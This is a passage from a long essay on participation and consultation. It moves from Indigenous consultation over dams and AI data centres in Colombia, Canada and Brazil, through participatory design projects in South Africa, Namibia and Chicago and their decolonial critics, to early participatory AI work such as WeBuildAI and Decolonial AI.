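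The payments kept people alive, but communities that used to feed themselves from the river came to depend on the money. Their leaders feared that some would agree to let the company flood more land if it extended the payments.

The ruling also gave the Embera legal arguments they had lacked when the dam was built. Over the next decade, the Embera used the rules on consultation to help stop the company from enlarging the dam, and by 2010 the environment ministry had refused the company a licence for the new phase. The Embera lost part of their territory, won compensation for it, and delayed a further loss. Earlier consultation might not have saved the river, because Convention 169 would have let the government build the dam after hearing their objections.

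### Why the talks went wrong

Rodríguez-Garavito calls the shift from arguing about land to arguing about legal formalities the "displacement effect". An oil company and a people who regard oil as sacred have little basis for discussing drilling, but they can argue about how many days' notice a meeting needs. Courts also find such questions easier. The original disagreement then returns at every stage, which is one reason the parties repeat the same arguments without making progress.

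In 1997, Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the government to consult the U'wa, who live in the east of the country, before allowing seismic exploration for Occidental Petroleum. Their allies celebrated, but the U'wa rejected the ruling because they wanted the project cancelled. They asked why anyone would summon them to a hearing when "they know what we will say". The ruling gave them a right to be heard but, unlike Collier's Act, did not let them vote no.

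In practice, companies usually organised and paid for the consultations. Rodríguez-Garavito travelled to several on company transport, along with the officials who were supposed to witness them and had no other way of getting there. A former official of the environment ministry told him that the state often relied on information from the company, including studies by anthropologists on its payroll. Asking the company to pay is reasonable, since it will profit from the project, but the official in charge of consultations said that the company also convened the community.

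Armed groups made the inequality much worse. A leader of the National Indigenous Organization of Colombia (ONIC) told Rodríguez-Garavito, "There is no negotiation when you have a gun to your head." At least nine Indigenous leaders who opposed the Urrá dam died violently. In 2001 paramilitaries murdered Kimy Pernía, who led the Embera resistance. Carlos Castaño, the paramilitary commander, told the French philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy that Pernía "was blocking the operation of the dam". Elsewhere, armed groups drove out a community's representatives before the consultation began, so the company met only those who had stayed behind.

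Agreements reached in this way are poor evidence of consent, and people sometimes dispute whether they exist. The government, the company and some Embera communities say that the Embera accepted the filling of the Urrá reservoir in 1999. Other Embera communities deny it.

Yet the formalities could also help the weaker side. Every question about who was notified, who speaks for a community or who pays the translator can become a court case that holds up a mine. Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a national forestry law in 2008 and a rural development law in 2009 because the government had not consulted Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities. But relying on the courts made communities dependent on lawyers. The Embera leader ended his slides by telling the visitors that they should say what to do, because he was "only an Indian".

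Rodríguez-Garavito chose places for their extreme violence and valuable resources, so his cases do not show how often consultation fails in calmer places. They are good evidence of how it can fail even where people have strong formal rights, since Colombia's courts had gone further than almost any others in the region in recognizing those rights.

### A colonial technique or a right

In *The Right to Consultation and Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2015), Bustamante treats consultation as part of how Latin American governments manage natural resource extraction, and considers most of these governments authoritarian in this respect. If that is right, consultation mainly helps mines get built by keeping their opponents occupied with meetings. Rodríguez-Garavito partly agrees, finding that the World Bank and mining companies readily adopted consultation once negotiators had removed the stronger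 demands for self-determination.

Consultation resembles indirect rule when a government decides which people count as Indigenous, whether a project affects them and who represents them. According to *Prior consultation in Latin America*, an article about Colombia, the right to consultation has given local groups more reason to define themselves as "indigenous" or "tribal". Fals Borda counted men who had left the Zenú as "poor settlers", but a family in that position today would have good reason to call itself Zenú. Doing so may mean recovering an identity that earlier governments discouraged. But the state still decides whether to recognise that identity, much as the Bureau of Indian Affairs once decided what counted as a tribe.

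Bustamante notes that Indigenous peoples themselves demanded the ratification of Convention 169. Their organisations spent years in Geneva arguing for consent, and ONIC's general secretary, a lawyer, said that after the 1991 constitution Colombian leaders had urged his generation to study law. Lugard's subjects had no comparable part in writing the rules they were governed by. Indigenous communities in Guatemala have gone further, organising their own consultations and voting decisively against mining.

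These readings can be reconciled, because Indigenous movements won the right to be consulted while governments mostly kept the right to decide. There is no evidence in this history that officials copied consultation from indirect rule, so the case for documented descent is weak. The case that colonial conditions never ended is stronger, especially in Canada, where the Crown signed treaties for First Nations' land and also decides how much consultation each First Nation is owed.

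### An AI data centre in Treaty 8 territory

AI companies need land, electricity and often cooling water for their data centres, so people can have a large stake in AI without using it. In December 2024, Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary's company announced Wonder Valley, a $70 billion AI data centre campus south of Grande Prairie, Alberta. The site is in the Treaty 8 area, where the 4,000 members of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation have rights to hunt, fish and trap. The Crown and several First Nations first signed the treaty in 1899.

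Walker (2026), in *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front*, reports that the province licensed the Municipal District of Greenview to take up to six million cubic metres of water a year for Wonder Valley from the Smoky River, near the nation's lands. The campus would eventually need 24 million cubic metres, according to Appel (2026), in *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court*. The nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, worries about drought and about heat from the site. He asked the province and the company for their designs and technical reports so that the nation could assess them.

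| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Alberta decides that it does not need to consult the nation and does not tell it |
| 10 February 2025 | Greenview applies for the water licence |
| 14 February 2025 | The minister for Indigenous relations tells the nation that nobody has applied |
| 2025 | The nation asks a court to review the licence |
| January 2026 | The nation obtains the November 2024 decision through a disclosure order |
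| April 2026 | The provincial appeals board finds that the nation is "not directly or adversely affected" |
| 13 August 2026 | A judge rejects O'Leary Digital's attempt to have the court case thrown out |
| September and October 2026 | The nation files two more cases, over the lack of an environmental assessment and the level of consultation |

O'Leary Digital said the nation should have named it in the lawsuit. To prove its interest in the water, the company gave the court a 59-page agreement with the municipality, but only five pages were readable. Justice P. K. Johal found that the company's interest was contingent and speculative, and ruled that it could not "withhold basic information" and then blame the nation for failing to discover it. The ruling let the case continue. It did not stop the project or decide whether Alberta should have consulted the nation. The company appealed on 21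 August and said its plans had not changed.

Weisberg (2026) reports in *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* that, in the October case, the nation objects that Alberta chose to consult at the "lowest possible level" and gave it 15 working days to respond to the plans. Alberta has some precedent for light consultation. Treaty 8 lets the Crown take up land for other uses, and in 2005 the Supreme Court placed consultation on a winter road through Treaty 8 territory near the bottom of the sliding scale. But the court called that road fairly minor, and a 7.5-gigawatt industrial site is much harder to describe that way. Because the nation has treaty rights, the main dispute is likely to be over how much harm the project might do. An environmental assessment would examine that harm, but the province says data centres do not need one.

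The court was due to hear the water case in December 2026. If the nation wins, the court will most likely order Alberta to consult it properly, after which Alberta could grant the licence again.

### The Anacé and TikTok's data centre

Construction is further along in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, where the company Omnia is building a data centre for TikTok near the Anacé people. Brazil has ratified Convention 169. On 10 September 2026 federal prosecutors announced a lawsuit, which federal public defenders had also signed. *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* (Monteiro, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to keep the centre from operating until the authorities have consulted the Anacé and the project has a full environmental impact study. The state had approved the project through a simplified licensing process, which prosecutors had questioned in 2025.

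Barbosa (2026), in *Flechas da resistência contra as violências do "progresso"*, writes that the Anacé have pressed a claim in the area for more than two decades and describes them as confronting the AI industry. It is less clear how much of the centre will serve AI, since Monteiro mentions only TikTok. In July 2026 a mission from Brazil's National Human Rights Council visited three Anacé territories to hear their complaints, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026).

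Work on the site had begun in January. By September the first building's structure was complete, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026), and Omnia still planned to open in July 2027. Its director for Ceará said that the lawsuit concerned only the operating stage and did not prevent construction. No ruling had been reported by early December. If the court orders a consultation, the data centre will already be largely built when the Anacé discuss it, as the project affecting the Embera was when the court ruled in their case in 1998.

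## Participatory design outside Europe and its decolonial critics, 1994–2026

The Anacé and the Sturgeon Lake Cree were responding to projects that companies had already planned. In 1994 Jørn Braa, a Norwegian doctoral student, went to Cape Town hoping that township residents could help plan a public system. He knew the Norwegian union projects well, and in 1996 he was working at Nygaard's old institute. But most people in the places he had in mind had no formal job, so they often had no employer to bargain with and no union to bargain for them.

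### Health records after apartheid

Apartheid South Africa had fourteen central health departments: a general one, three for the white, Asian and "coloured" (mixed-race) populations, and ten for the "homelands" and other territories the state had set aside for Black people. Mahmood Mamdani regards apartheid as a form of indirect rule. Braa, Sahay and Monteiro (2023), in *Design Theory for Societal Digital Transformation*, explain that the departments shared no data standards, so nobody could easily compare the health of one racial group with another's. This was convenient for the apartheid government. The new government of 1994 wanted local districts to run basic health care for everyone, so the districts needed figures they could use.

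Anti-apartheid health activists, university staff and two Norwegian students, including Braa, started the Health Information Systems Programme. One of its three pilot districts was Mitchell's Plain, a commuter town near Cape Town that the apartheid government had created for "coloured" people. Braa (1996), in *Community-based Participatory Design in the third world*, reports that health workers there spent at least half an hour a day adding up statistics. Each clinic sent its head office a 30-page booklet of raw data every week and got little or nothing back. One worker called this "a waste of good time". Braa thought head offices wanted details such as the address of every home visit to check up on their staff.

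Residents' organisations wanted to use the data politically. Tuberculosis was widespread in Mitchell's Plain, and project members discussed mapping the cases and overcrowded houses separately. If the patterns matched, residents could demand better housing. Some specialists thought a health system should hold only information that its managers could act on. That would have excluded the map of overcrowded houses, because clinics do not build housing.

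Braa hoped the community could play the part that unions had played in Norway, because he credited organised townships, rather than a general strike, with bringing down apartheid. But the community was politically divided. Health committees mostly allied with the African National Congress had elected its information committee, and then the rival National Party won the local election. Health staff also "sidelined" residents in meetings, where the talk turned to forms, indicators and databases. The Norwegian metalworkers had spent months in study groups before they challenged their employers' use of computers. Braa concluded that residents too needed their own technical expertise.

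The project's greatest success was with health staff. It negotiated a short list of essential figures for every clinic to report, and users tried out early versions of the District Health Information Software (DHIS), a program to handle them. For the first time, districts could analyse their own data and compare themselves with their neighbours. Provinces could add their own items as long as they also reported the national ones, which resolved disagreements that had held up a national standard.

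The project had no new funding in sight by October 1998, when it held an open day to mark the end of the pilot. Visitors from Eastern Cape province wanted the software, while national officials were more interested in how the team had got people to agree on a list. By 2001 DHIS was the national standard.

The DHIS software fitted South Africa so closely that it was hard to use elsewhere. In pilots in other African countries, staff had to carry data from district to province on USB sticks or send it by email. The University of Oslo began a web-based version in 2004, and Kerala, whose left-leaning government liked free software, was the first to use it. More than 80 countries have since adopted DHIS, including Norway and all but two of the African countries south of the Sahara. The activists of 1994 had fought with government departments, but their successors receive money from the World Health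 Organization, the Global Fund and other large agencies.

Braa and his two co-authors are longstanding members of the programme and chose to describe its turning points. Their account is good evidence of how the software spread, but weaker evidence of its effect on patients. The residents' side of the project seems to have developed more slowly. Byrne (2004), in *A participatory approach to the design of a child-health community-based information system*, described South Africa's system as based on health facilities. Clinic data leave out children who are never brought to a clinic. Byrne worked on a community-based system for vulnerable children.

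### Being participated

In Namibia, researchers had trouble with the design methods. A team at the Polytechnic of Namibia began a project in 2008 to help Herero villagers record what their elders knew about plants, livestock and healing, because young people were moving to the towns and no longer learning it. *Being Participated* (Winschiers-Theophilus, Chivuno-Kuria et al., 2010) describes the team's visits to two sites in the east of the country.

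Participatory designers usually want each person to speak for themselves. In these villages, people of lower rank were not expected to give opinions in public, though nobody formally forbade it. At meetings, elders and a few younger people sat in a circle, and the elders did most of the talking. Heike Winschiers-Theophilus had already found that two methods did not suit Namibian groups: brainstorming and "future workshops", in which people criticise their present situation and imagine a better one.

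A facilitator is also supposed to stand outside the group and treat everyone alike. The team's most important member in the field had grown up in one of the villages, and his relationship with each person depended on his age, sex and family. He could win people's trust because he was not neutral. But among the elders he was a youngster, who was supposed to listen and not ask questions or start activities. The women and younger researchers also took the quiet roles that villagers expected of them, whatever their rank at the university.

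The researchers tried several ways of designing the system together:

| Method | What the researchers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Community meetings | Views on recording and sharing knowledge | Villagers watched an elder's recorded stories and began to debate how their own knowledge system worked |
| Interviews with individual women | Uses for recordings in daily life | The women suggested ways to keep up family ties, but some seemed uneasy, and all ended the interview by saying they had other work |
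| Trying a prototype | A test of how people would label and find videos | Nobody taking part had touched a computer before, and the screens were full of text |
| Sorting printed video stills | A way to organise the collection | People joined in but often could not tell what a clip was about |
| Making a map of the village | A way to find videos by place | People who walked straight to a plant through dense bush were unsure where to put it on the map |

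The mapping result is awkward for Robert Chambers, in whose work Indian farmers had quickly mapped their own wells. It suggests that a method that frees people from experts in one village can make them look less knowledgeable in another. It does not show that maps are foreign to everyone outside the West, since the Indian farmers had no trouble with them.

Over time the villagers took charge of the work. They were busy for most of the day, so the researchers often waited without knowing whether a planned session would take place, and joined in whatever else was going on. Before the mapping session, an elder advised them not to use toy cows and trees because these would make the exercise seem less serious. On the day of the session, an elder took the group, without being asked, to four places where herbs grew and picked a sample at each. The researchers call this "being participated". They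 found the loss of control uncomfortable at first, then a relief.

The villagers had more control over the visits than over the project. Researchers in the capital had come up with the project, and German students who knew nothing about the setting built the first prototype. The team was not sure that villagers saw themselves as designers. Some hoped that videos of their life would show the government how badly they needed water and electricity. Like the residents of Mitchell's Plain, these villagers saw an information system partly as a way to get something its designers could not provide.

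The elder owed his position to the village and the researchers could not have removed him, so working through him differed from indirect rule, despite the resemblance. A more serious worry is that following local custom gave most influence to people who already had it. Private interviews could have bypassed the elders, but the women were uncomfortable being interviewed by three researchers with a camera.

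*Being Participated* explains much of this through Ubuntu, the idea, found in many African languages, that a person is a person through other people. It extends its lessons to sub-Saharan Africa in general, but two Herero sites are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Two years later, in *Community Consensus*, Winschiers-Theophilus, Bidwell and colleagues (2012) still considered "user involvement" a vague idea that covered very different practices.

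### Methods with a home country

In *Postcolonial Computing*, Irani, Vertesi and colleagues (2010) offer a more general explanation for such difficulties. They argue that participatory design is not inherently better than other methods, and that when it works, it works because it draws on local habits. In Scandinavia these included a long tradition of union involvement in decisions at work. They apply "postcolonial" to more than former colonies because they think colonial history has shaped every country's wealth, power and ideas about who needs help, including Sweden's and China's.

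They also reject treating culture as a fixed set of national traits. That objection applies to *Being Participated*, which contrasts "Western" with "African" values, although its evidence is more complicated. The researcher from the village was an academic in the capital and a junior relative at home, and he could behave appropriately in both.

In one of their cases, an American health charity wanted to sell water filters to poor households in India. It hired an Indian design firm to test them with families who drank dirty river water and often fell ill. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres and found few such families. Many villagers were satisfied with their water, and those who complained mostly blamed too much fluoride, which the filter could not remove. "Where is the poverty?!" one designer asked. The charity kept its filter because the technology was cheap and already available,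 and the designers relaxed their criteria for participants. Meanwhile, local activists were campaigning for a public solution to the fluoride problem.

These villagers gave inconvenient answers, unlike those in David Mosse's project, who had asked for what the project could supply. Their answers made no difference because the charity had decided what the problem was before the designers set out.

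Irani and colleagues divide design into meeting people, describing what was learned as a list of requirements, and turning those requirements into technology. Something can be lost at each step. In one video call, a researcher suggested that a Yolngu woman from northern Australia and her brother could discuss a traditional story on camera for a university class. Yolngu brothers and sisters avoid each other, and she was staying on land where her family had no authority to tell that story. Going back to where they could tell it meant relying on a poor satellite connection. A designer who sees the story as content to store would not think to ask who may tell it, or where.

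They also point out that development projects often send finished technology from rich countries to poor ones, much as colonial trade sent manufactured goods. DHIS partly fits this pattern, since Oslo coordinates the software and international donors pay for much of the work. But anyone can use the code freely, groups in each country run their own versions, and more than 50 students from the Global South have earned doctorates at Oslo. Some of the Mozambican graduates later held important posts in their country's health ministry.

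Criticism of research itself is older. Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a Māori scholar of education, wrote in *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999) that "research" was probably "one of the dirtiest words in the indigenous world's vocabulary". European researchers had measured skulls, carried off objects and stories, and written accounts of Indigenous peoples that colonisers then treated as the truth about them. In her view this work was part of colonisation, because it let outsiders decide what counted as knowledge and who was capable of it. Smith wanted Indigenous people to direct research rather than give it up, and suggested asking of any study who owns it, whose interests it serves, who framed its questions and who will write it up. By these tests, the Namibian project does fairly well on whose interests it served, but outsiders had framed its research question.

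Designers took up similar ideas in the 2010s. According to Futuress, eight design researchers with ties to the Global South launched a group called Decolonising Design in June 2016. *What Is at Stake with Decolonizing Design?* (Abdulla, Ansari and colleagues, 2018), a roundtable held by online messaging, went further than Irani and colleagues. In it, Matthew Kiem argued that nobody could take out the "bad" colonial parts of design and leave the rest of the profession as it was. Ahmed Ansari said that the things designers make also shape what people can imagine, so he wanted a history of technology that drew on the perspectives of colonised peoples and of those modernity had left behind.

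Tristan Schultz, who is Aboriginal and Australian, warned that designers' mapping techniques could force messy social relations into tidy categories. The Herero villagers' map gives this some support, because they spent more time discussing the people and activities in the clips than placing the clips on it. But the roundtable is mostly theory, so a designer who accepted all of it would still have to work out how to apply it.

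### Crayons and sticky notes in Chicago

*Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (Harrington, Erete and Piper, 2019) describes what went wrong in two series of workshops that the researchers ran in Chicago. Two of the three researchers are Black women from working-class families.

The first series was about health. Thirteen older African Americans from a residential senior centre, all with incomes under $20,000 a year, met five times for about two hours. They made collages, photographed their surroundings, brainstormed and built paper models of their ideas. Some of the researchers had spent months volunteering at the centre beforehand, handing out food and going to meetings.

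Residents still distrusted Northwestern University, which employed two of the researchers. Some remembered its hospital using Black people in studies while denying them equal treatment as patients. One cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived Black men with syphilis about their treatment, and said, "I have right to have my doubts." Others complained that researchers collected surveys and never contacted them again.

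The Chicago residents also objected to the coloured pencils and markers. One compared the session to an activity for "fifth graders or little kids". Yet UTOPIA's typographers had worked happily with a cardboard printer. The most likely explanation is that the typographers' union had asked for a new system and the cardboard stood for equipment they might use, whereas the residents had no assurance that the session would lead to anything.

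Brainstorming failed here for a different reason than in Namibia. The residents were willing to speak, but the exercise required them to set aside cost and access, which were the problems they faced. They wanted something they could do without relying on the university or the city, and one of their mock-ups was a petition to the housing authorities. They were also careful about what they told the researchers. The workshops took place where they lived, and some feared that complaining about things like mould in the carpets would make it harder to renew their leases.

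The second series had two three-hour workshops on how the city used technology, with 55 participants in all. They marked local strengths and problems on a large map of their neighbourhood and proposed solutions. Some found the exercises strange or dull, and the pink and coral sticky notes drew laughter. One Black woman, noticing that the researchers came from DePaul University, said, "And for them it's a research project. That don't sit good in my heart."

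Harrington and colleagues call the design workshop a privileged, white, youthful and middle-class activity. Their evidence is stronger in the first series of workshops than in the second. Of the 37 people in the second series who gave their details, 34 had some college education, and their average household income was at least $60,000. Only one identified as Latino, although the series was meant to reach Black and Latino communities. Some of the participants' boredom may have come from spending three hours on sticky notes more than from race or class.

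Their recommendations are practical:

- Find out what a university has done in a neighbourhood before starting work there, and stay in touch after the study ends.
- Let people tell the stories they choose, without pressing them for private details that could hurt them.
- Judge ideas by whether residents find them useful, even if the answer is a petition and not a new technology.
- Pay residents as designers, or offer them other support in return for their time.

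Following this advice takes time that research grants rarely cover. It also burdens researchers whom residents see as part of their community. People asked the leader of the second series to give talks at a church, arrange campus tours and help at a food pantry. She used the findings to argue for an annual grant for small community organisations and joined the board that oversees it, which may have mattered more to residents than anything written on the sticky notes.

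### Land or better methods

Harrington and colleagues describe changing the workshop as a way to "decolonize" research. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had objected to this use of the word in "Decolonization is not a metaphor" (2012), arguing that decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous peoples. Their main concern is settler colonialism, in which newcomers take land to make it their home. When settlers talk of decolonising schools, methods or minds, Tuck and Yang say, they can relieve their guilt without giving anything back. They also criticise Freire's conscientisation, because a settler can reach a critical understanding of colonialism and still keep the land.

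They also reject using "colonial" for every kind of oppression. They distinguish settlers and Indigenous peoples from enslaved people and their descendants, whom colonisers brought to the land as labour. By this standard, the Chicago workshops were not decolonisation, because even if Black residents gained full control of the research, the city would still stand on land that the Potawatomi and other peoples had lost. Likewise, recording the elders' knowledge in Namibia does not return the land to the Herero, who lost much of it to German settlers in the early twentieth century.

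Tuck and Yang do not claim that fairer workshops are worthless, so the disagreement is partly about the word "decolonise". But the word affects what institutions think they owe. A university that has "decolonised" its methods may consider the matter settled, having given up little. poco.lit.'s *Decolonization is not (just) a metaphor* (2023) describes Tuck and Yang's article as a powerful argument against overusing the term, though the brackets in its own title suggest a compromise.

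Several design researchers have accepted the criticism. *What Is Needed for Change?*, an essay on decolonising design, agrees that decolonisation is not a metaphor and applies the argument to universities, which it considers important sites of colonial power. It warns that including new people and ideas can protect institutions from deeper change. Kiem had made much the same point in 2018, saying that academics could easily learn new terms or add a few texts to a course. Schultz had collected late-2016 invitations to decolonise computing, theology, love and "all things", and admitted that his own group was part of the trend.

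This reply is honest, but it leaves its authors in a difficult position, since most of them work in universities and few designers have land to return. A designer can still refuse to work for a company on disputed land, or use technical skills to support a people's land claim. Either choice would support decolonisation in Tuck and Yang's sense without being decolonisation itself. Other designers may prefer to describe better workshops as fairer or more accountable, and Harrington and colleagues mostly show how to make them so.

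The word "decolonising" has continued to spread despite this argument. Edwards (2026) writes in *Trusting and Discomfort* that universities have absorbed decolonising as another form of academic output and taken the politics out of it.

The Participatory Design Conference, where Braa and the Namibian team had presented their work, met in Windhoek in 2014 and in Sibu, in Malaysian Borneo, in 2024. *Reframing Participation* (Villari and Scupelli, 2026), apparently written for the 2026 conference, deals with inclusion in areas such as migration, prisons and health care. Villari and Scupelli conclude that representation and access are not enough, and that inclusion requires lasting relationships, time and conditions that allow people to keep taking part. Their conclusion is a good answer to the Chicago residents who never heard from researchers again, but a weaker one to Tuck and Yang, because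 a university can keep up a relationship with a people for decades without returning any land.

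## The first participatory AI projects and their critics, 2018–2023

Birhane and colleagues point out that AI largely missed the debates about participatory design in personal computers and office software because it was still a speculative academic field at the time. In the 2010s, police forces, employers and hospitals began using systems that learn from past records to make predictions about people, and some of these systems did obvious harm.

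*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) collects examples of algorithmic discrimination. American police used predictive software that relied on records of discriminatory policing, and a recruitment tool discriminated against women. In health care, a widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra help by predicting how much their treatment would cost. People who have received less care have cost less, so the algorithm could rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally ill white one, and it rejected Black patients at a higher rate.

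People sometimes rejected algorithms designed to be fairer. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. Residents objected, and the city never adopted it.

Developers also depended on the public for data. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, needs huge numbers of examples. Many of these were pictures and text that some people had made and others had labelled. Usually, neither group had any say in what the model was for.

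### A vote on where the food goes

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect spare food from shops and canteens and take it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. In 2019 its employees chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day each employee handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save work and share the food more fairly. Sharing food more fairly can mean longer journeys, because donors are often in wealthier areas and the nearest recipient may not be the neediest.

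Lee and colleagues spent a year designing the algorithm with 23 staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and other factors. A machine-learning program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also set the weights themselves, then keep either the program's model or their own, whichever seemed closer to their beliefs.

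For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three recipients, the one a model ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

Suppose there are five models. Three belong to volunteers who mainly want short drives, and these subtract 2 points from a recipient's score for each mile and add 1 for every 10 percentage points of poverty. The other two belong to pantry workers, and these subtract 1 point for each mile and add 3 for every 10 percentage points of poverty.

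| Recipient | Distance | Poverty rate | Score in each volunteer's model | Score in each pantry worker's model | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 2 miles | 10% | −3 | 1 | (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6 |
| Food pantry | 5 miles | 30% | −7 | 4 | (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 |
| After-school club | 12 miles | 50% | −19 | 3 | (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2 |

The pantry wins, although three of the five models rank the shelter first, because no model ranks the pantry last. Compromises like this often win under the Borda rule. But if the after-school club is closed that day, only two recipients remain and a first choice is worth one point. The shelter then wins by 3 to 2, although each model still ranks the shelter and the pantry in the same order. Whoever decides which organisations are on the list can therefore affect the result without voting.

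The algorithm made recommendations, and the charity's employees still made the final choice. In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the employees had, without reducing efficiency. Participants thought the process was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers had been making decisions.

Participants had much less control over the rest of the project. The charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. The researchers chose the voting rule and selected the factors that stakeholders had mentioned most often in an earlier study and for which reliable data existed.

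The clients who ate the food had no vote. *WeBuildAI* explains that they generally did not know how food reached them and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers said they would recruit more people from minorities and look for a way to include clients. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle, but people can learn how a system works. When Nygaard's team met a similar lack of knowledge among the Norwegian metalworkers, it set up study groups.

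*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects more broadly to this kind of project, taking as its example the algorithms that assign pupils to schools. It argues that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. For instance, a parent can rank schools on a form but cannot use it to say that the local school needs more money. The objection is stronger against a school district, which could improve its schools, than against a food charity, which can do little about poverty in Pittsburgh.

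*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) still suggests the voting method as one way to govern AI systems built from many people's models, though the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Participation as labour

A year after the Pittsburgh project, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI already depended on a great deal of participation, most of it unacknowledged. Drivers who use Google Maps supply the data for its traffic predictions, and people who pick out photos on a website to prove they are human are labelling those photos. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work".

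ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that appeared in 2009, is the best-known example. Its creators took the pictures from the web and hired more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries to check what they showed, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. That was more countries than participatory rural appraisal or South Africa's health software reached, but the workers only sorted pictures for a collection that researchers had planned. According to Birhane and colleagues, publications often fail to mention such workers, and the usual protections for research participants often do not cover them.

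Birhane and colleagues also say that people participate only if they know they are participating. By that standard, the photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet did not participate, while the Mechanical Turk workers at least knew they were doing a job. Photographers might want to be asked for permission, and workers might want better pay and some credit. Sloane and colleagues recommend consent, a way to opt out, and compensation, which would address both groups' complaints.

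It is still unclear whether labellers count as research participants. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) notes that a checklist from the main association for language-technology researchers treats them as a separate group. McKee used a language model to search the papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, and found that about 9 per cent collected new data from people. Of these, roughly a quarter reported an independent ethical review, a quarter paying participants and 17.5 per cent obtaining consent. Some of the others may have done these things without saying so, but psychologists are expected to report them.

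Sloane and colleagues contrast this labour with participation as consultation, in which designers ask people for their views during a short project, and participation as justice, in which designers and communities form long partnerships that benefit both. They doubt that companies can manage such partnerships. A software company makes money by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, but a partnership has to begin again in each new community.

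The cost described in this argument is real, but it does not make the work impossible. South Africa's health software spread widely while local groups ran their own versions, though donors paid for much of it. A company would have to persuade its customers or shareholders to pay.

### Decolonial AI and reverse tutelage

Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to explain why the harms of AI so often fall on the same people. They used the term "coloniality", from Latin American theorists, for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They found such patterns in biased decision systems, low-paid data labelling, the testing of software on people with weak legal protection, AI rules that rich countries write, and AI projects for international development.

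Their examples vary in how colonial they are. New Zealand's government first aimed its predictive tools for child welfare at Māori families, who still live under the state that colonised them. The case of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, is less clear. Mohamed and colleagues say it tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in Britain and the United States, partly because the African countries had weaker data protection. Exploiting weaker laws abroad resembles colonial experiments on subject peoples. But Kenya voted after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, so its election could not have been a test for those votes.

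The word "colonial" seems to add least to the example of the recruitment tool that discriminated against women, because an employer can prefer men without having a colonial past. Mohamed and colleagues trace such biases to racism, class inequality and patriarchy with colonial roots. They acknowledge that dividing the world into centres of power and peripheries can oversimplify it, and warn against "speaking for the oppressed".

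They propose that AI researchers keep questioning the assumptions in their technical work, help to renew political communities, and learn from the people their systems affect. They call this last idea "reverse tutelage", because the periphery teaches the centre. Mollema (2024) argues in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* that this idea risks repeating an old story in which a generous North allows the South to take part.

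The criticism matters in practice because a company that invites people in Nairobi to teach its engineers still chooses the teachers and decides whether to act on what they say. Fals Borda had a similar problem even though he shared the peasants' cause, because he still decided what to publish about them. Mollema would keep reverse tutelage but make it a two-way exchange and extend it to affected groups everywhere, including in rich countries. That would bring in more teachers without giving them more control over the company.

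*Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) applies the idea of coloniality to the supply chain behind AI, from mining to data labelling. In one case, an outsourcing firm hired Kenyans to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, less than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, and some said the material had left them mentally scarred. Muldoon and Wu caution against treating everything Western as bad, and point out that China has been both a victim of European powers and an expanding power. The case for giving the Kenyan workers better pay and psychological support holds whether or not the arrangement is colonial.

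### Seventeen questions

Mohamed and Isaac also wrote *Power to the People?* with five other researchers. Besides its short passage on indirect rule, the paper sets out several limits of participation in AI.

Birhane and colleagues argue that a company's consultation cannot replace democratic government. Citizens have rights and officials are accountable to them, whereas people on a company's panel have only the influence the company gives them. They think decisions of major public concern, such as those about law enforcement, need the stronger legitimacy of democratic institutions.

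They also distinguish participation from inclusion. Someone can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting, as the man in the reserved seat on an Indian village council did. A person may also participate by refusing to join.

Critics worry about co-optation even in projects that communities run themselves. Masakhane, a network of volunteers working on African languages, shares its data, and companies could use that data to build profitable products that do little for the people who speak those languages.

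They add that some benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. That is a fair warning against crude cost-benefit tests, but it doesn't justify assuming the benefits exist. The researchers in Sierra Leone had looked carefully for changes in trust and inclusion and found almost none.

Birhane and colleagues end with 17 questions for anyone planning a participatory project. Some of them bring out the strengths and weaknesses of the Pittsburgh project:

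| Question, in brief | Answer for WeBuildAI |
|---|---|
| Can participants question whether the tool should exist? | The charity had already decided to introduce an algorithm |
| Is there room for disagreement? | Yes, each participant's model could rank recipients differently |
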